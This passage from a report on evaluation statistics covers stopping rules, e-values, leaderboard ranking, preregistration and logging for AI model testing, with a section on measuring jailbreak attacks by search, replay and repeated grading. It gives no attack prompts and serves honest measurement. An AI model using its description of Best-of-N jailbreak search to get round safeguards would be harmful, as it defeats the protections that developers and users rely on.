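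| Method | Result | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the counts | 6 in 160, or 3.75% | As an estimate, if all the teams report |
| Multiplying the e-values | 27 | If the teams are independent, or each starts after the last one finishes |
| Averaging the e-values | 5.9 | However the teams' results are related |
| Dividing the largest e-value by three | 4.0 | However they are related, if the reader knows that three teams ran the test |

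Multiplying the e-values treats the three runs as one long bet, in which each team stakes what the previous team won. If the promise is true, Team C's e-value averages at most 1 whatever happened before the team started, so the product also averages at most 1. The product of 27 is enough to dispute the promise, even though Team C ran its test only because the earlier results looked alarming.

The product has to include every team's result. If Team C had not reported its disappointing run, the product of the other two results would have been 62, and the evidence would have looked more than twice as strong.

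Multiplying e-values can also mislead when the teams share something, such as their prompts. Suppose the promise is about the average over all possible prompts, and the three teams used the same 20. If those prompts were unusually effective, all three e-values would be too high, and multiplying them would count the same luck three times. Averaging is still valid here because, if the promise holds, each e-value averages at most 1, so their mean does too, however they are related. However, averaging can't combine three weak results into a strong one.

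If the only published e-value is the largest, a reader can divide it by the number of teams that ran the test. The result can't exceed the average of all the e-values, since none of them is negative. If 20 teams had run this test and only Team A had published, its e-value of 11.9 would become 0.6, which is no evidence against the promise. A reader who doesn't know how many teams ran the test can't correct the e-value.

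Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials. Whether a second or third trial takes place often depends on the results of earlier ones, and an ordinary meta-analysis ignores this. Judith ter Schure and Peter Grünwald call the problem accumulation bias. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2022), they propose a living meta-analysis that multiplies e-values across trials and updates the product whenever new data arrive, including data from trials still in progress. Researchers can check the product at any time and use it to decide whether another trial is worthwhile. AI evaluators could keep a similar running product for a widely tested claim about a model, as long as each team joined before seeing its own results.

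### Ranking many models at once

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, and its users look at it constantly. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the rankings 200 times. Methods designed to have a 5% error rate for a single look produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu et al., 2026) introduces SERPANT, which controls both sources of error for leaderboards based on people's votes between two answers. SERPANT keeps a running e-value for every ordered pair of models, so "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" have separate e-values. These e-values control the error from repeated checks.

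SERPANT accounts for the many comparisons by dividing the permitted error equally among the pairs. Ten models form 90 ordered pairs, so an overall error rate of 5% requires an e-value of 20 × 90 = 1,800 for each claim. The chance of ever making a false claim about the ranking is then at most 5%. Evidence for a real difference grows exponentially with the number of votes, so reaching 1,800 takes only about two and a half times as many votes as reaching 20.

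Once SERPANT has established that A beats B and that B beats C, it also infers that A beats C. This adds no risk of error, because the new claim can be false only if one of the first two is. SERPANT also uses past votes to choose which models to compare next, concentrating on the pairs that are hardest to separate.

Khosravi and Huo extend the idea to benchmarks where every model answers the same questions. Their method starts with all possible rankings, including those with ties, and discards a ranking when the average e-value against the claims it implies reaches 20. It reports that model A beats model B only when every remaining ranking puts A above B. This finds every difference that dividing the allowed error among the pairs of models would find, and sometimes more, because it doesn't have to guard against combinations of errors that no ranking could produce.

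Both kinds of method can fail if they count related answers as separate evidence. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found that methods assuming independent questions sometimes declared a winner when comparing a model with itself. Their method scores each group of related questions, such as the turns of one conversation, as a single block, then compares models over repeated runs of the whole benchmark. On a set of school mathematics problems, it settled 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two runs.

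These methods control errors among the models on the list, which Khosravi and Huo require the organisers to fix in advance. If a developer tests 27 variants elsewhere and enters only the best one, the leaderboard's error rate doesn't account for that selection.

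## Recording the stopping rule and judging a finished report

Correcting a result for early stopping, extension or selection requires facts that usually only the evaluators know, such as how long they planned to continue and how many earlier runs they left out. They can record most of these facts in a page written before the run and a complete log kept during it.

### A one-page plan

The plan below is for the evaluator testing the developer's promise that p is at most 1%. It uses the corrected five-look design from "Planning interim checks and extensions in advance".

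| Entry | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model produces the harmful output in more than 1% of attempts, averaged over a fixed list of prompts |
| One attempt | A new conversation with one prompt drawn at random from the list, and one response |
| Maximum length | 100 attempts |
| Looks | After 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 attempts |
| Thresholds | Dispute the promise at three harmful outputs on any of the first four looks, or four on the last |
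| Extension | Nobody may extend this run. Any later attempts form a second run with its own report |
| Crashes and re-runs | Repeat an attempt only if the logs show that no request reached the model. Count every other unfinished attempt as a failure |
| Grader | A written definition of the harmful output; the grading model's name, version, instructions and temperature; a person who reads every flagged response before each look |

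The evaluator draws prompts at random because attempts succeed more often on some prompts than on others. If they draw afresh from the whole list for each attempt, every attempt has the same chance of success, equal to the average over the list, and the counting behind the thresholds stays correct.

The definition of one attempt determines which other results an evaluator can compare with her own. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a careless comparison of attack success rates to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. They also separate the criteria for success from the judge that applies them, because the judge is often a poor proxy for the criteria. A team that has recorded both can rescore every saved response if it finds a fault in the judge, without changing the claim.

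Under this plan, the evaluator who stopped at two harmful outputs in 40 attempts would have had to continue. It also helps to write down beforehand the sentence each outcome will justify. If the count never reaches a threshold, the sentence is "we did not establish that the rate exceeds 1%". A team that has already agreed on those words is less likely to announce that the developer kept its promise.

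A team that expects to want more attempts should change the entry on extensions before it starts. It could use an e-value, for example, and let the head of testing continue whenever there is money left.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a fuller model for such a document. Evaluators send the plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third of six phases, before they collect any data. The final report lists and explains every departure from the plan. The outline calls for a "pre-defined sampling strategy" but doesn't mention a stopping rule, so evaluators need to add one.

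When a team departs from its registered plan, for example because the provider withdraws the model after attempt 70, it should record the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen the results. A time stamp proves only that the plan existed by a certain date. A team could still register five plans and publish only the run that worked, so the report should state how many plans the team registered for that model.

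### Which procedure fits which situation

| Situation | Procedure | Fix before the run | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Fixed-length run with no looks | Number of attempts | Successes, attempts, Wilson interval |
| A few planned checks | Group sequential design, such as O'Brien–Fleming | Maximum length, looks or spending function, thresholds | The look at which the run ended, with an adjusted estimate |
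| Continuous monitoring | E-value or confidence sequence | The bets, or the rule for updating them | The value or interval at the end, counting from the first attempt |
| Precision target | Fixed length if the rate is near 50%; otherwise a confidence sequence, or optstop with its safeguard for rare successes adjusted | Target width, random order of questions | Width reached, attempts used, method |
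| Search for a first success | Free search, then a fixed number of replays | Spending limit, number of replays | The output, the total effort, the replay rate |
| Many teams | Pooled counts, or combined e-values | A shared list of runs | Every team's result, including the failures |

The sections "Methods that stay valid whenever the run stops", "Stopping when a Bayesian estimate is precise enough" and "Interpreting results when many people run the evaluation" explain the last four rows. When a run fits more than one row, e-values are usually the safest choice, because they remain valid after unplanned looks at the results and can be combined across teams. The row for continuous monitoring applies to an evaluator who can't say what would make her stop.

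### What to log

For every attempt, the log should contain:

- its place in the run, its start and end times, and the purpose of the run
- the full prompt and response, with every tool call if the model is an agent
- the model version, provider, settings and limits
- how the attempt ended, including crashes, timeouts and attempts that the tester abandoned
- the grader's version and verdict, and any later human decision

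The team should also note each interim look, who took it and what they decided.

Abandoned attempts are the easiest to lose from the record. Suppose a red-teamer makes 100 attempts, gives up on 40 after a first refusal, and gets one harmful output. Her success rate is 1%, but if she saves only the 60 conversations she finished, it will appear to be 1.7%.

With a complete log, other people can regrade the outputs with a different grader, calculate success within any smaller number of attempts, or find out what result an earlier stopping point would have given. The order of the attempts can also rule out some suspicions about why the team stopped when it did. For example, two harmful outputs in the first 20 attempts are already significant against a limit of 1%, so a team that went on to attempt 100 wasn't stopping at the first significant result.

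The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators keep the logs of both the tested model and the judge, and the code version. Each run should carry a tag that marks it as debugging, development or the final test. Evaluators have to add the tag before they see the results, since a disappointing final test is easy to relabel as debugging.

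Debugging can also bias a result. The network suggests starting with small runs to check that results are "broadly in the expected range", and investigating large differences from the developer's own scores. Both help to find broken tools, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only after a surprising score will miss the ones that produced the score she expected. She can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of transcripts whatever the score.

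### Replaying a successful attack

The winner's curse also affects the attacks that a search picks, so the search's own success count overstates how well they work. Suppose a team tries 50 attack prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 20%. The best of the 50 will typically succeed in about five of its ten tries. If the team replays that prompt another 50 times and counts only the replays, the measured rate will be near 20%.

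Evaluators have to fix the number of replays in advance, and the right number depends on the claim they are checking. Twenty are enough for an attack that supposedly works most of the time, since 16 successes would give a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. If an output appears in 1% of runs, it takes 299 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. The evaluator who got her first harmful output on attempt 30 might plan 300 replays of that prompt and see the output twice. She would then report separately that the search succeeded on attempt 30 and that 0.7% of replays produced the output, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.4%. Even if no replay had reproduced it, the original output would still be real, provided that it was graded correctly.

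To claim that an attack works on harmful requests in general, the team also needs to test it on requests it did not use in the search.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, describe what happens without this step. They used a published attack method to find a jailbreak prompt for an open model, then replayed the prompt against the same model. The prompt worked in 5 of 10 attempts, although the method's published success rate was 80%.

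The two numbers measure different things. The 80% is an attack success rate, which often allows many tries at each request, and it came from a different model that was closed and had extra safeguards. The 5 in 10 is the per-attempt success rate of one finished prompt, and ten replays leave a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. The replay therefore doesn't refute the published figure, but it does show that the figure is little help in predicting whether a particular prompt will work again.

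Most of their study concerns repeated grading. They tested four attacks on five open models and counted a jailbreak only if the grader rated it harmful every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero, so random variation in the grader caused all of it.

An example from Monteuuis and colleagues suggests that a single verdict does not inflate success rates, although they conclude that it does. Seven of its ten responses are clearly harmful, and three are borderline, each with a 50% chance of a harmful verdict every time it is graded. Grading each response once gives 85% on average, which is the correct average chance of a harmful verdict. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row gives almost exactly 70%, but this is a stricter measure, and the result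 falls as the required number of verdicts rises. An attack that works 80% of the time would succeed in ten independent replays in a row only 11% of the time, so reporting the number of successes in ten is more informative. Setting the grader's temperature to zero doesn't make it accurate, because it can then make the same mistake ten times.

They also tried a stricter search, which accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. This made the resulting attacks more consistent, but fresh replays are still necessary because a long search can accept an unreliable prompt by chance. A prompt that works half the time passes this check about once in 1,000 tries, and their Best-of-N search could examine up to 10,000 candidates.

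Replays also have to be real repetitions. If a model always gives the same response at temperature zero, ten replays provide no more evidence than one. Some models still vary at temperature zero. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times at that setting, the responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Reading a report with no stated rule

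Most published reports don't state a stopping rule, so a reader has to work out how much the omission matters. She can calculate the result under the most and least favourable rules that the testers might plausibly have followed. If the conclusion holds under both, she can accept it.

In a hypothetical report, a security company writes that it got a harmful output in 3 of 62 attempts (4.8%), and that this is significantly above the developer's limit of 1%. The company doesn't explain why it stopped at 62.

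| Possible rule | Chance of such a result if p is exactly 1% | Does the claim survive at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| The company planned 62 attempts | 2.4% | Yes |
| It planned to stop at the third harmful output | 2.4% | Yes |
| It checked after every attempt and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 | 9.1% | No |
| It made five runs of 62 and published the best | 12% | No |

The first two rules give the same probability because "at least three in 62 attempts" and "the third by attempt 62" are the same event. Haldane's correction still lowers the estimate from 4.8% to 3.3%.

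Under the third rule, the company would stop if the first harmful output came by attempt 5, the second by attempt 35 or the third by attempt 82. If p = 1%, the company has a 9.1% chance of stopping by attempt 62. The lower end of the exact 95% interval for p also falls, from just above 1.0% under the first rule to about 0.4% under the third.

The claim therefore depends on a rule that the reader doesn't know. She should accept only that the model can produce this output, and only if someone has checked the transcript. She should also ask the company for its log, which might rule out the third possibility.

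Five harmful outputs in 62 attempts would have been strong enough evidence whatever made the company stop. An e-value calculated with 5% as the alternative rate would be 298, which passes the threshold of 20 and would still pass if this were the best of 14 runs. With three harmful outputs, the same e-value is only 11. The reader has to choose the 5% for reasons unrelated to the report, for example because that rate would worry her.

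A reader can make any result look worthless by imagining a thousand unpublished runs, so judging which stopping rules are plausible takes some knowledge of the testers. The five runs in the table would cost $62,000 at $200 an attempt and about $3 at one cent, so hidden runs are much more plausible when attempts are cheap. A company that sells protection against jailbreaks has more reason to stop on a high count than a company that sells the model.

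When testers report no harmful outputs, the main worry is that they restarted the count after an earlier one. The reader needs to know whether they made any attempts before the ones they reported.

Some reports leave even the sample size unclear. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, with five runs per prompt. A success rate of 80% would have a 95% interval from 67% to 89% with 50 runs, and from 79% to 81% with 5,000. The rates they quote for individual attacks, such as 96%, 86%, 80% and 32%, are all multiples of 2%, as any rate from 50 runs must be, so it is safer to assume the wider interval. Their minimum checklist for reporting attack success rates includes the number of repeated checks and the grader's temperature, but not the maximum number of candidates the search may try.

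### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 covers repetition and uncertainty much better than stopping. The International Network tells evaluators to run several trials per question, to choose the number of questions with a power analysis where possible, and to report standard errors or intervals. Its guidance has no step for deciding when a run should end, who may extend it or how to correct for interim looks. Preregistration is listed as best practice in the glossary, but is not an instruction in the main text. The guidance also leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results, where an unrecorded stopping rule does some of the most damage.

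Its most useful rule for this purpose is to keep 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test and not look at them while adjusting prompts and settings. An evaluator can then revise her methods freely without contaminating the reported score. The score is less precise, however, because it rests on fewer questions. If she keeps 125 of 500, the 95% interval near a 50% pass rate widens from plus or minus 4.4 points to plus or minus 8.8. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and with a small benchmark she may need a larger share.

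In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), which describes its practices as preliminary and asked for comments by March 31. Researchers at Princeton University replied in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because one agent may always fail the same tasks while another with the same score fails different tasks each time. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. Five runs will usually reveal a failure if an agent fails a task half the time, but if it fails 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that they will show no failures. The comment doesn't propose a rule for when to stop.

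The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An undisclosed stopping rule undermines at least internal validity and reproducibility, so a strict reading of the code would require developers to disclose it. The code also expects developers to budget for re-runs and to fix bugs or refusals that might have lowered a score. This is reasonable when the main danger is underestimating a model, but re-running only the attempts that went badly raises the score in the same way as retrying failures.

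The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. That interval assumes that nobody chose the number of questions after seeing some of the answers, but the document doesn't list the stopping rule among the things to disclose. The document also advises evaluators to withhold details that would help attackers. A team can follow that advice and still publish its stopping rule, along with the time and outcome of every attempt, because none of this reveals how the attack works.

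### Whether a plan hampers exploration

Good red-teamers follow leads. A red-teamer who notices on attempt 12 that a model is careless with a certain kind of request should pursue it at once, but a plan that commits her to 100 prompts from a list would prevent that. The Government of Canada gives a related warning that overly rigid reporting standards can encourage gaming or limit innovation.

This is a good argument against planning the search, which an existence claim doesn't require anyway, but a much weaker one against planning the replays that follow. A team with 40 hours could search however it likes for 36 of them, with software logging every attempt, and spend the last four on a fixed number of replays. The plan for those replays takes a few minutes to write. Carro and colleagues include a red-teaming project among their worked examples, in which the team searches for prompts that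 make GPT-3 produce many false statements. Their protocol allows changes after a pilot test as long as the team documents them.

Dividing the work like this doesn't help if the claim is about the search itself, such as "an expert needs seven hours to break this model", because a replay can't measure that. For such a claim, the team has to establish before the search how long it may last, what counts as working time and what the expert already knows about the model.

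Publishing a plan too early is also risky, because a developer who reads it could prepare the model for exactly those tests. The team can avoid this by leaving a sealed copy with a third party and publishing it with the results. It should also finish the replays before telling the developer about the attack, because a quick fix would make the original success rate impossible to measure.
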